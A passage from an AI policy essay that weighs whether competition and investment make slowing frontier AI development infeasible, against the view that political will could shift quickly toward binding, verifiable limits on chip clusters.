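The difference matters for policy. Gan's 30-month deadline assumes a rival a year behind. If the rival were only six months behind, the deadline would fall to 24 months. Safety work would take at least 17.2 of those, leaving less than seven to spare. Anthropic's policy has a similar weakness. The company must judge whether it has a "significant lead", but the policy's appendix on competitors doesn't specify how many months that means.

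### Money and political will

Industry insiders who doubt that slowing is possible usually point to money. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that companies will spend more than $7 trillion on scaling AI over the next five years, and they have to earn a profit on that investment. OpenAI and Anthropic are preparing to sell shares at valuations of trillions of dollars, and investors will expect their models to keep improving. If the models don't improve, customers can switch to cheaper open-weight ones.

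This is a strong argument against one company slowing down alone. It is weaker against a rule that applies to everyone, because customers could not then switch to a better model elsewhere. Companies could still make money from existing models, and Rodriguez thinks that businesses and scientists have barely begun to use what these models can do. But investors who had paid for much better models would lose money and would probably lobby hard against the rule.

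Carlsmith accepts that there are serious barriers but expects that political will could change dramatically as AI transforms the world. Governments have made enormous efforts before when they cared enough, and they already have treaties such as the Chemical Weapons Convention and inspection bodies such as the International Atomic Energy Agency. Rodriguez reports that two thirds of Americans think AI is moving too fast, a view held across the political spectrum. Burnham told the parliamentary committee that it was "unbelievable" how quickly AI had grown as an issue since he took office in July.

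The two views lead to different predictions. If competition makes slowing infeasible, companies will keep pausing for a few weeks after an incident and then catching up. They will loosen their commitments further when rivals get close. The American government will keep its rules voluntary, and its talks with China will produce warnings and shared tests but no inspections of data centres. The G20's compact will have no means of enforcement.

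If political will can change quickly, a frightening AI incident or a wave of job losses would probably lead to binding limits on AI development within months, with support from politicians who now oppose them. Earlier signs would be governments starting to spend heavily on verification, and American and Chinese officials beginning to discuss how to count each other's AI chips.

The actions of governments and companies so far fit the first view better, though public opinion fits the second. The attack on Hugging Face and the incidents that followed led to pauses and a voluntary accord but no American law that limits the pace of development. This counts somewhat against the idea that incidents produce political will, though these incidents did little damage. Public opinion is also weaker evidence than it looks, because people who tell pollsters that AI is moving too fast may not be willing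 to give up anything to slow it.

Both views could also be right at different times, if governments become willing to slow down only after the best opportunity has passed. In the example with 90,000 chips, a government that waited two years would have to find clusters a ninth of the size to prevent the same model from being trained. It would also have to act while automated research was making it more harmful to fall behind. Registering large clusters of chips and developing ways to inspect them now would cost little compared with the $7 trillion and would let governments act much sooner if they changed their minds.
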